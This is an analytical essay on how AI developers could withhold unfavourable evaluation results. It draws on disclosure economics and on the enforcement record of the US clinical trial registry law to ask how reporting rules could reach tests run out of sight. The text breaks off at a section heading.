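# Selective disclosure of AI evaluations and how reporting rules can reach tests run out of sight

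## Evaluation reports and what silence about a test reveals

Selective disclosure means publishing some test results and withholding others, so that readers get a biased picture. It is an old problem in medicine and consumer products, and it now arises in artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and can choose which results to publish, within the limits of the law. A reporting rule is the obvious remedy, but every such rule needs a reporting trigger, which is the fact that brings a test under the rule, such as where the test took place or whether the company released the model. A developer that would rather not report can run the same test in a way that avoids the trigger.

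How much selective disclosure matters depends on what outsiders conclude when they hear nothing. Economists have studied this question since the early 1980s, and their answer depends largely on whether outsiders know that a test took place.

### What developers test, and when

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, in order to inform a decision about its safety or use. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Developers also use red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than with ordinary tools such as internet search.

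Testing can happen at almost any point in a model's life. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the developer saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Anyone with access to a checkpoint can run the same evaluations on it as on a finished model. The developer then tunes the model further and adds safeguards, which produces more versions, only some of which refuse dangerous requests. A round of evaluations usually comes shortly before release. The developer's staff may also use the model internally for a time, and some models are only ever used this way. Testing continues after release because the developer keeps changing the model and outsiders can now access it.

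The public hears least about AI models when they are in internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose the safeguards on these models and whether anyone has stress-tested those safeguards. It also notes that a developer may be reluctant to share stress-test results that point to weak safeguards.

In-house teams do much of the testing, and outside organisations such as METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute do some. The public then sees a model report (also called a system card or model card), in which the developer describes the model and its test results. These reports vary a great deal. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complained that many of them omit basic facts about how the developer ran a test, and proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological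 benchmarks, drawn up with advice from 23 experts. Their checklist covers, among much else, whether a report names the exact model version tested, which safeguards were active during the test, how many times the testers ran it, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, they suggest that the developer show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

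A report that met the whole checklist would let readers judge the tests it contains, but the checklist has no item for listing the tests the developer ran and left out. This gap extends beyond this one standard, whose stated subject is the quality of reporting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes internal evaluation results among the things that developers know and policymakers often don't.

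### Seven ways round a reporting rule

Suppose a rule does demand every result of a certain kind. A developer can still arrange matters so that an unwelcome result falls outside it, or never comes into existence:

- Another place. The rule covers tests in one country, and the developer runs the test in a different one.
- An earlier time. The duty begins at release or shortly before, and the developer tests a checkpoint months ahead of that.
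- Another version of the model. The developer tests several variants and reports on the one that did best, as Meta did with private variants on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. Or it reports only on a version with safeguards in place, which, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, makes the model look less dangerous than it may prove once users find a way past them.
- Another company. A subsidiary, a contractor or a partner runs the test and holds the result.
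- Another label. The developer calls the exercise research or debugging, and the rule speaks only of evaluations.
- A different measure. The developer reports the test, but scores it in a way that readers did not expect and cannot compare.
- No test at all.

Developers can change a measure for honest reasons. For the report on its o3 model, OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a published biology benchmark, from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can improve a test, and object only when readers cannot follow what changed. Still, developers who choose their own measure have a predictable incentive to pick one that reveals less. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) modelled sellers who design their own tests and found that simple pass/fail tests, which don't show how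 narrowly a product passed, are likely to dominate.

### Why silence ought to be damning

There is a respectable argument that none of this needs a rule beyond a ban on lying. Grossman (1981) illustrates it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with more would have said so and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller states the true number.

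Economists call the process unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Smith, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9, so every student between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the silent average falls to 2.45, so everyone above that figure reveals their grades too, and so on down. Only a student at the very bottom has nothing to gain from disclosure. Paul Milgrom reached the same result independently in the same year as Grossman.

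Applied to AI, the argument starts from the premise that everyone knows a developer ran a bioweapons evaluation on its new model. The developer would have published a reassuring result, so if it publishes nothing, readers should assume the worst result that the facts allow. A developer with any better result should therefore publish it.

The argument holds only if readers can check what the developer publishes, the developer loses nothing by publishing, and readers assume the worst when it publishes nothing. The last condition did not fully hold in laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* reports that the researchers gave some participants private information and let them reveal or withhold it. Those participants revealed good news and withheld bad news, and the people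 on the receiving end were not suspicious enough of silence. Even readers who are suspicious enough must also know that the developer has a result, and in AI they often don't.

### When outsiders cannot tell whether there was a test

Dye (1985) argued in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that company managers withhold information that rivals could not use against them because investors don't know whether the managers have any information to share. A manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the model further, and it applies closely to a developer that may or may not have run an evaluation.

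Suppose a model's quality, as the test would measure it, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 is the result the developer would most like to publish. The developer has a result with probability *p*. Otherwise it has none and cannot prove this. It wants readers to estimate quality as highly as possible, so it will publish good results and hide those below some cut-off *x*, and the task is to find *x*.

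Readers who hear nothing must weigh two possibilities. Perhaps there was no test, which has probability 1 − *p*, and then the model is of average quality, ½. Or perhaps the developer tested and hid the result, which has probability *p* × *x*, and then quality lies somewhere between 0 and *x*, with an average of *x*/2. The readers' estimate on hearing nothing is the weighted average of the two:

estimate = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *px* × *x*/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *px*]

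A developer whose result is exactly *x* must be indifferent between publishing and hiding. If it publishes, readers put quality at *x*. If it hides, they use the estimate above. So the two must be equal, and multiplying out gives

*px*² + 2(1 − *p*)*x* − (1 − *p*) = 0

The positive solution of this quadratic equation is

*x* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) ÷ *p*

The share of all developers that are hiding a result is therefore *p* × *x*, and the chance that a given silent developer is hiding one is 1 − √(1 − *p*).

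| Chance *p* that the developer has a result | It hides results below | Share of all developers hiding a result | Chance that a silent developer is hiding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

At *p* = 0.5, a developer can withhold the worst two-fifths of possible results, and even readers who reason flawlessly will credit it with a quality of 0.41, though the hidden results average half that. This hurts developers that never tested, because they are of average quality and readers mark them down to 0.41 as well. They would like to prove that they have nothing to hide. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, explain that they mostly can't, because a private auditor has no way to discover whether a company holds information it has not mentioned. A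 government is better able to find out, since it can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath.

The third column of the table shows that the number of hidden results rises as testing spreads from half of developers to three-quarters, even though each tester hides less, and falls only after that. Suppression substantially limits unravelling until readers are almost certain that a test took place, and 90% certainty is not enough.

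Assuming that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 simplifies the arithmetic but isn't essential. Smith derives the cut-off condition for any distribution of quality, and shows that with a bell-shaped one the probability of disclosure depends only on the chance that the manager has information, not on how uncertain people were about quality beforehand. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that this uncertainty does matter when information is processed with noise, and that firms then disclose less where it is greater. If that carries over to AI, we should expect the most silence about new and poorly understood models.

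A registry is an official or public list in which studies are entered before anyone knows their results. The US law on drug trials is the best-known attempt to make one compulsory. Once a test is listed, readers know that the developer has a result or soon will, so the model's *p* for that test is close to 1, and unravelling can happen even if nobody is fined for silence. A hidden test site lowers *p*. Suppose the registry catches every test at home, and one in ten of the developers with no entry has secretly tested abroad. For that group *p* is 0.1 and the cut-off is 0.49, so those who tested abroad can hide almost the whole bottom half of results. The first developers to use such a gap can hide the most, because readers still assume that a missing entry means no test. As more developers use it and readers catch on, developers can hide less.

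Some arrangements keep *p* low on purpose. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on outside evaluators who work with a developer, sets out options for what the public should learn from a review. One option is to tell the public nothing, not even that the review took place. The argument for this is that it protects sensitive material and may make developers more willing to let evaluators in. But by the reasoning above, the public can then infer nothing from silence.

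The effect of penalizing developers caught hiding a result depends on who receives the money. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) adds to the model an investigator who sometimes discovers that a seller withheld information. The seller must then compensate the buyer in proportion to the overpayment. Over a wide range of cases, raising the compensation made sellers disclose less, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. A fine paid to the state would not raise the price in this way, but in the same model it changes the seller's choice only once the expected fine exceeds what the seller gains by withholding.

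### When publishing has a price

Everything so far assumes that publishing is free. If it costs a fixed amount *c*, some developers do better by staying silent even when everyone knows about the test, so no registry can remove this incentive. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, developers withhold results below 2*c*, so a cost of 0.1 keeps the bottom fifth hidden.

Disclosing an alarming result from a dangerous-capability test can also show competitors how advanced a model is, because models that can do alarming things are usually advanced. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement warned people who needed to patch their systems, but it also let competitors know that Anthropic had built a model able to find such flaws.

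*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a hazard and may be far ahead in its research, though rivals can't see whether it is. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, which also benefits the laboratory, but it may lead a rival to speed up. That hurts a laboratory with a big lead more than one without, so in the model the advanced laboratories keep quiet more often.

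An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose 60% of the laboratories with hazard evidence are advanced. Issuing a warning is worth 1.4 to a laboratory, before subtracting a reporting cost of anywhere from 0 to 5. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and any other loses 1. The rival gains from speeding up only if the chance that the warning came from an advanced laboratory is at least 40%. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings, advanced laboratories report 8% of the hazards they find, and the others report 18%. If a subsidy raises the value of a warning to 2.1, reporting rises by half, to 12% and 27%, and the rival speeds up after three-quarters of warnings. The mix of laboratories issuing warnings stays the same, so an observer who studied only the published reports would not notice that the rival speeds up more often.

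Ding finds that a warning lowers expected accident risk if the laboratory's only reason to give it is to prevent an accident that would hurt the laboratory too. Its willingness to warn then shows that the protection outweighs the added risk from racing. Outside rewards for reporting can break this guarantee. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can also sharply reduce how often a public warning prompts a rival to race, which is a reason to consider rules that send some results only to a regulator.

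### When a duty to publish means fewer tests

If silence works because outsiders can't tell whether there was a test, the natural response is to require developers to publish whatever they find. Economists have long worried that such a rule could discourage testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) states the paradox: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose." When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested and is hiding something, so the seller may as well test and publish. If disclosure is mandatory and sellers comply, silence means that there was no test, so buyers assume the product is average rather than bad.

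Suppose each developer in the table gets a payoff equal to the readers' estimate of its model minus the cost of any testing it does. Testing costs 0.05 for half of the developers and 0.6 for the other half. The second group never tests, because 0.6 is more than a test could earn them.

With no duty, the first half of developers test, so *p* is 0.5 and a silent developer gets credit for 0.41. A developer that tests publishes a result above that figure and hides it otherwise. Having this choice is worth 0.17 on average, more than the 0.05 that testing costs. Of all developers, 29% publish a result, 21% hide one, and half have none.

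Suppose all developers must publish every result, and they comply. A developer that doesn't test gets credit for 0.5. One that tests can also expect 0.5 on average, minus 0.05 for the test. So no developer tests, which means the rule ends the results developers used to publish as well as the ones they hid.

The example favours its conclusion by assuming that the developer has no use for the result except to show it to other people. Suppose that testing also finds faults worth 0.1 to the developer to fix. Then the half of developers with low testing costs would test with or without the duty, and the duty would work as intended, because readers would see all of those results instead of only the better 59%. The duty's effect therefore depends heavily on how much developers want the results for their own purposes. Many have promised to run dangerous-capability evaluations and need the results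 to decide on safeguards, so they will probably keep running those tests under the duty. They have much less reason to keep running exploratory tests that nobody has promised and that might turn up something awkward.

Polinsky and Shavell analyzed the general case, in which firms can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Even if firms must disclose what they learn, they can use it to set prices, so those for which testing is cheap enough still test. But they test less than they would if they could stay silent. Allowing silence therefore leads to more tests and more published good news, but the bad news stays hidden. Society can gain or lose on balance, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition for when it gains. For consumer products, the extra good news might outweigh the harm from hidden bad news. That is harder to imagine for dangerous capabilities, where the bad news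 is the reason for testing.

Other work offers less support to opponents of disclosure duties. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded that voluntary disclosure leads people to acquire too much information, and that a duty to disclose is socially desirable for sellers. Buyers, however, may need the freedom to keep silent if they are to look for useful information. His conclusion assumes that seller and buyer start out equally ignorant.

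Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, dropped the assumption. In their example, a homeowner has long suspected that there is water under the house and could hire a surveyor to check. If owners must disclose what the surveyor finds, those with strong suspicions do better to sell the house unsurveyed. When the information is useful because it allows someone to repair the damage, the duty deters the owners who most ought to investigate. The duty is still the better rule in their basic model, because without it no seller would reveal bad news. Allowing silence is better only in some extensions, such as when the seller could make repairs before the sale.

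AI developers are in a very similar position. A developer that has watched a model during training has suspicions about it before any formal evaluation, and a duty to publish the results would be most burdensome for the developers with the most reason to worry.

Herresthal, an economist at the University of Bonn, compared hidden and observable testing when the decision maker has a higher safety standard than the tester. If the decision maker already leans strongly enough towards keeping the product, the tester can exploit secrecy, and hidden tests leave the decision maker worse off when the two disagree only mildly about safety. If they disagree enough, both are better off with hidden tests. Making every test visible therefore does not always help the regulator, though a regulator would need to know a good deal about the developer's preferences to tell which case applies.

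Strict liability is one of two circumstances that remove the problem in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation don't care what the tests showed, so a duty to publish has no effect on sales or testing. Liability for negligence doesn't have this effect, because a firm that takes due care pays nothing and its customers still bear the risk. Strict liability also wouldn't help much where the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

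The other is a requirement to test. If a government could control exactly which tests companies run, a duty to publish could not discourage any of those tests. In practice, regulators don't know enough to do this well, and test requirements tend to be narrow. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for anyone heavier.

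## The US law that makes drug companies register trials and post results

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will not approve a new drug without clinical trials, which are experiments on people, so a company that wants to sell a drug can't avoid unfavorable results by not testing it. Until the 2000s, though, companies could largely choose which trials doctors heard about.

### How hidden trials led to a registry

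In June 2004 New York State sued GlaxoSmithKline over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold in the US as Paxil. Doctors were prescribing it to children and teenagers, although the FDA had approved it only for adults. The state alleged that the company had run at least five studies on young patients, published only one, and held back results that pointed to little benefit and a possible rise in suicidal thinking. GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing, but in August it paid $2.5 million to settle and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. Doctors could hardly have noticed that studies were missing, because they had no list of the company's trials to compare with the journals.

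The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, mainly to help patients find trials they could join, but few companies used it. Medical journals changed that before Congress did. From 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include several leading journals, refused to publish a trial unless the researchers had registered it before enrolling anyone. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, puts new registrations at about 30 a week before the policy and 220 a week in 2006 and 2007. The journals had no power to fine anyone, but researchers badly wanted to publish, so they registered their trials.

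The journals did not demand results, however. Congress added that duty in section 801 of the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, or FDAAA.

### What the law requires, step by step

The duty applies to an "applicable clinical trial", in which researchers assign people to treatment with a drug, biological product or medical device that the FDA regulates. The trial must also have at least one of three links to the United States, which McDermott, a law firm, lists in its guide *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*: a site in the country, an FDA permit to test the product, or a product made in a US factory and exported for research.

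Phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people, are exempt. They usually involve 20 to 100 people and are meant to find a safe dose. Phase 2 trials test whether the drug seems to work in a few hundred patients, and phase 3 trials are meant to confirm that it does in up to 3,000. The exemption makes a large difference to what the public sees. Among company trials active in the 2010s, Cunningham and colleagues found reported results for 21% in phase 1, 71% in phase 2 and 80% in phase 3. Small feasibility studies of devices and observational research are also exempt. Writing on the FDA's behalf in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) said that fewer than 15% of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023 appear to be covered.

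Each trial has one "responsible party", normally the sponsor, who initiated the trial and has authority over it. The sponsor can pass this duty to the scientist in charge. A company that hires a contractor to run its trial is therefore still responsible for posting the results.

The responsible party must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, long before anyone can know the results. Results are due one year after the "primary completion date", the day of the last participant's final examination for the trial's main outcome. The responsible party must report the main and secondary outcomes and any harm to participants, and include the full protocol and analysis plan.

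The law allows some delays. A company seeking approval for a new product, or for a new use of an old one, can postpone posting results by filing a certificate before the one-year deadline. It must then post them soon after the FDA decides, and within two years even if the FDA has not decided. The regulation counts those two years from the filing of the certificate, not from the primary completion date as Califf and colleagues do, so results can lawfully appear three years after the main measurements ended. A responsible party can also ask for an extension for good cause, or for a waiver.

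Under the 2007 law, sponsors did not have to report results from trials of products that the FDA never approved. A company could run a trial, get a bad result, abandon the drug and tell the public nothing. A regulation known as the Final Rule now requires results from all applicable trials with a primary completion date on or after January 18, 2017, whether or not the product ever reaches the market. A federal court ruling of February 2020, described in *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, extended the duty to trials from the decade before that cutoff, but only where the product was later approved. An AI reporting rule that begins at release would leave the same gap as the 2007 law, since a developer could shelve a model after an alarming test and report nothing.

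The penalties are heavy on paper. The FDA first sends a "pre-notice", which gives the responsible party 30 days to correct the problem, and may follow it with a formal notice of noncompliance. It can then seek up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding. If the results are still missing 30 days after the formal notice, it can seek up to $10,000 more for each further day. Adjusted for inflation, the daily maximum is $15,107, or about $5.5 million a year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors regarding unpublished clinical trial*. The government can also withhold research grants and, in principle, prosecute. But the daily fine cannot start until the FDA sends a formal notice, however late the results are.

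### Counting the missing results

The 2007 law was so vague that nobody outside the FDA could say with confidence how many companies were breaking it, which hampered the first attempts to measure compliance. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson and colleagues, 2015) looked at trials that were highly likely to be covered. Only 13.4% had posted results within 12 months of completion, and 38.3% had done so by September 2013. But a closer review of a sample suggested that 45% of the industry-funded trials had never been required to report.

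The Final Rule fixed much of this by tying its definition of an applicable trial to data fields in the registry. Three Oxford researchers, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, used those fields in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (*The Lancet*, 2020), the first full compliance audit under the rule. They downloaded the whole registry at least 15 times a month from March 2018 to September 2019 and wrote software that applied the legal definition to every entry. At the last download, the registry held 316,342 trials. Of these, 4,209 were applicable, more than a year past their primary completion date and without a certificate of delay. The researchers excluded any trial if the data left doubt about whether its results were due.

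Of those 4,209 trials, sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 (40.9%) and either on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). They had submitted none for the other 1,523. The on-time share had stopped rising in July 2018.

Concealment does not explain all of this. After adjustment for other differences, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. The US government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%. Sponsors with the most registered trials had nearly 12 times the odds of those with the fewest, which seems to be more because their staff know the procedure than because they have less to hide. Still, company trials that missed the deadline were more likely than other late trials to stay unreported. Deliberate withholding could explain that, but so could small companies going out of business.

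In its own count, published in April 2026, the FDA found no results for 29.6% of the studies its staff considered highly likely to be covered by the law. On March 30 the agency had messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily.

The campaign group TranspariMED notes in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* that a widely used independent tracker put the missing share at 21.5%, which differs from the FDA's figure. The FDA's announcement doesn't list the trials or give the period they came from, so nobody outside the agency can fully reconcile the two. The figures probably differ partly because the law's coverage of a trial sometimes depends on whether it is part of an application to the FDA, which the registry keeps confidential. DeVito and colleagues had to drop trials whose coverage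 depended on that fact, whereas the FDA can check its files. Even with a good registry, the public can only partly audit compliance if the scope of the duty depends on facts it can't see.

The law also helps auditors by making sponsors responsible for keeping their own entries accurate. If an entry wrongly makes a trial look overdue, the sponsor is still in breach. An auditor can therefore take the registry at face value, and a company can't answer a charge of lateness by saying its entry was out of date.

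The Oxford group's institute still maintains a public tracker, Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*. It ranks sponsors, lists individual trials with the number of days they are overdue, and compares the fines the government could have imposed with those it has claimed. The institute updated the data on November 3, 2026, and says it runs the tracker because the FDA doesn't track compliance publicly. People have also used the registry to count missing results that no law requires. In October 2020, thirty UK universities had 1,468 trials without results on ClinicalTrials.gov, but only four of these breached the US law by the tracker's criteria at the time.

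None of these counts can include unregistered trials. This weakness is tolerable for drugs because a phase 3 trial involves hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients, and the researchers will probably want to publish it in a journal that requires registration. A developer can evaluate an AI model with a few employees and a copy of the model, so far fewer people would know about an unregistered test.

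### Eight notices and no fines

McDermott counted 232 pre-notices between 2013 and the spring of 2026. Only eight had led to a formal notice, and the FDA had not fined anyone. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) gives the same totals and dates all eight notices to 2021 or later. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices and penalties still listed no fines in July 2026.

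The March 2024 version of FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance* lists a few letters from 2013, 2014 and 2016, then none until February 28, 2020. None of the letters date from the period that DeVito and colleagues studied. FDA resumed sending them in the month when *The Lancet* printed the DeVito audit, which may be a coincidence.

The FDA is slow to escalate. Its pre-notices gave recipients 30 days, but the formal notices came nine to 25 months after the pre-notices in the seven of eight cases where the FDA's page gives a date for the formal notice. The longest gap was for Mezzion Pharma, which received its pre-notice in December 2023 and its formal notice in January 2026.

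In March 2026, for example, the FDA wrote to the Canadian company Duchesnay about a trial in pregnant adolescents of Diclegis, a drug for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy. Duchesnay had entered results in the registry's system as recently as June 2022 but had never completed the submission, and the agency told the company that this did not count. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported that the agency sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and another company, Addex, in October. Duchesnay had already received its pre-notice, so the October letter was probably a formal notice, which would make it at least the ninth such notice.

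Califf and colleagues defend this step-by-step approach as very effective for the trials that receive notices. The totals are consistent with that, since only about 3% of pre-notices led to a formal notice, although the FDA also closes some cases without getting any results, for example when the company no longer exists. But even if the letters work on the sponsors who receive them, the law may not deter others. With a few hundred letters in 13 years and thousands of missing results, a sponsor could reasonably expect never to get one. The expected fine has therefore been close to zero, too small to outweigh more than a trivial gain from withholding results.

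Before the FDA can act, it must gather evidence that the law covers the particular trial. TranspariMED says this is so laborious because the law is badly written. The FDA told the magazine *Undark* that it chose mass emails in 2026 because they need fewer resources than case-by-case review.

The FDA has also chosen not to use its existing powers. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the agency to impose fines and publish its pre-notice letters. According to the FDA's reply (2024), the group argued that publicity might make enforcement more effective. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency agreed to publish the letters but refused to impose fines, citing its discretion.

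Campaigners disagree about whether the 2026 emails will do much. Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, expects hundreds of missing results to appear, because simple reminders from regulators have worked in Europe. Christopher Morten of New York University, who led the petition, fears that the effort is "more symbolic than substantive". TranspariMED plans to request the list of recipients and publicly name those that still haven't reported, which it can do only because all the trials have public entries.

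Reporting looks much better where a company needs the FDA to approve a drug. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials behind approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after the 2007 law. Companies had posted results for 10 of the 101 earlier trials and for all 41 of the later ones, mostly within 30 days of the drug's approval. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, 10 went unpublished and seven were published with a misleading interpretation. All six later trials without a positive result were published, one of them misleadingly, but six trials are too few to show much.

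A company that applies to sell a drug must certify that it has met its registry obligations, which probably helps to explain the difference. Like the journals' condition, this requirement applies when the company is eager to comply. It has no force over drugs the company has abandoned, and it doesn't guarantee that results appear quickly. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that results took more than a year to appear on average. Certificates of delay may account for part of that time.

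### What companies did after 2017

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, studied how companies responded to the Final Rule. Among company-sponsored phase 2 trials with at least one US site, the share with public results within 24 months rose from 68% for trials that ended in 2010–2016 to 78% for those that ended in 2017–2019. This is higher than the Oxford audit's figures partly because the economists left out universities and used a commercial database that records when results became public, whereas the audit counted only what sponsors had submitted to ClinicalTrials.gov.

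Reporting rose most for the trials that companies had most reason to hide. It went from 60% to 75% for unsuccessful trials, which here include inconclusive ones and those that stopped early, and from 85% to 92% for successful trials. The rule narrowed the gap but did not close it, so a missing result still suggests that a trial was unsuccessful. If two-thirds of phase 2 trials are unsuccessful, which roughly matches the share of drugs that get no further, then at the later reporting rates about 86% of the trials with no results after two years are unsuccessful.

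A before-and-after comparison shows that something changed around 2017, but anything else that changed at the same time could be the cause. For reporting, the timing makes the rule a convincing explanation. Companies reported at much the same rate in both periods during the first year after a trial ended. The rates diverged at the one-year deadline, when there was a spike of reports, mostly of unsuccessful trials. A general shift in attitudes would not produce a jump on that date. Publicity from the Oxford tracker might, because it names sponsors once they are late, so the figures can't separate its effect from the law's.

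The same companies also slowed down. The median phase 2 trial took about 700 days if it began before 2017 and about 900 if it began later. The share of phase 1 trials that companies followed with another trial of the same drug within a year fell from almost 70% to below 50%. Cancer trials that had been running for two years had about eight active sites before the rule and fewer than four after it.

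Cunningham and colleagues think that companies were waiting to learn from one another. An example with invented numbers shows how a modest rise in disclosure could have this effect. Suppose a company's trial costs $20 million, has a 30% chance of success and pays $100 million if it succeeds, so starting now is worth $10 million on average. A rival is about to test a similar drug. There is a 50% chance that the two drugs are bound to succeed or fail together; otherwise their results are independent. If the rival succeeds, the company's chance rises to 65% and its trial is worth $45 million. If the rival fails, the chance falls to 15% and the trial isn't worth running. Waiting to see the rival's result is therefore worth 30% of $45 million, or $13.5 million, before counting the cost of delay. If the rival publishes nothing, the company learns nothing by waiting and its trial is still worth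 $10 million.

If the delay costs a fifth of the value, waiting is worth $9.9 million when the chance of seeing the rival's result is 68%, so the company starts now. When the chance is 78%, waiting is worth $10.2 million, so the company waits. The example leaves out competition for customers, which gives companies another reason to wait, since a successful rival may take the market.

The evidence that the rule caused the slowdown is weaker than the evidence on reporting. Some of the slowdown began in 2015 and 2016, which could be because companies were preparing for the rule or because of something else. International guidelines on running trials also changed at about this time, though Cunningham and colleagues consider the changes too minor to matter. Their best comparison is with trials that had no company sponsor. Reporting within two years rose even more among these trials, from around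 20% to around 60%, but they showed little or no slowdown. This is evidence against paperwork as the cause, but it doesn't rule out a problem that affected only companies, such as competition for patients among makers of new cancer drugs.

More direct evidence comes from cancer trials. From 2017 on, these trials had fewer active sites when more trials of similar drugs had finished but not yet reported, as one would expect if companies were holding back until the results arrived. The relationship was much weaker before 2017. The data stop at the end of 2019, so the pandemic can't explain this pattern.

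This gives some support to a mild form of the worry that a duty to publish discourages testing. Companies still ran the trials, which they need for approval, but apparently took longer over them. In the economists' model, this delay can make full disclosure worse for society than partial disclosure if new drugs are valuable enough to patients. But the model leaves out what doctors gain from knowing which existing treatments fail, which was the issue in the paroxetine case.

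Competition affects both when companies test and whether they publish. Cunningham and colleagues cite Kao (2024), who found that companies withhold trial results after a competitor's drug wins approval. If the trial is registered, rivals can still see that it took place and that its result is overdue.

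## Drug trials run outside the reach of US and European rules

A company that runs a trial entirely outside the United States may have no duty to register it, and without registration outsiders can't count the trials missing from the public record. Companies now do a large share of their testing abroad. They seem to do so mainly for speed and lower costs, but a trial moved abroad for those reasons can be just as hidden as one moved to avoid a rule.

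### What ties a trial to the United States

The US requires registration only for trials with a link to the country. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), that link can be a US site, an investigational new drug application (IND) filed with the FDA, or a product made in the United States and exported for study.

US law bars unapproved drugs from interstate commerce, and an investigational new drug application (IND) exempts a drug from that ban so that a company can test it. The ban doesn't apply in other countries, so a trial with only foreign sites doesn't need an IND, though a company can choose to file one.

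The link through exports is broad. According to the National Library of Medicine, which runs ClinicalTrials.gov, any step of manufacturing in the US counts, including making the active ingredient or packaging and labeling the finished drug. The link also applies when the only US-made product is the placebo or the comparison drug.

Suppose a company based in Boston runs a phase 2 trial of a new asthma drug on 200 patients at hospitals in Brazil and Turkey. A Swiss factory makes and packs both the drug and the placebo, and the company doesn't file an IND. The trial has none of the three links, so US law doesn't require the company to register it or post its results, even though managers in Boston designed the trial, paid for it and will see the data first. Brazilian and Turkish law still apply, but the medical journals' registration policy doesn't constrain a company that wants to keep the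 result quiet.

A small change would bring this trial under US law, such as labeling the bottles at a plant in New Jersey or comparing the drug with an American-made inhaler. If recruitment is slow and the company adds a hospital in Texas after ten months, the law covers the whole trial from then on. The company must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient in Texas, and according to the National Library of Medicine, the entry must also include the Brazilian and Turkish sites. By then, though, the company may already have some idea of how the early patients are doing.

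For AI, the export link is the most useful of the three because it depends on where the product comes from, not where it is tested. A similar rule would cover a model trained in California wherever the developer sent a copy for testing.

### What the FDA can see abroad

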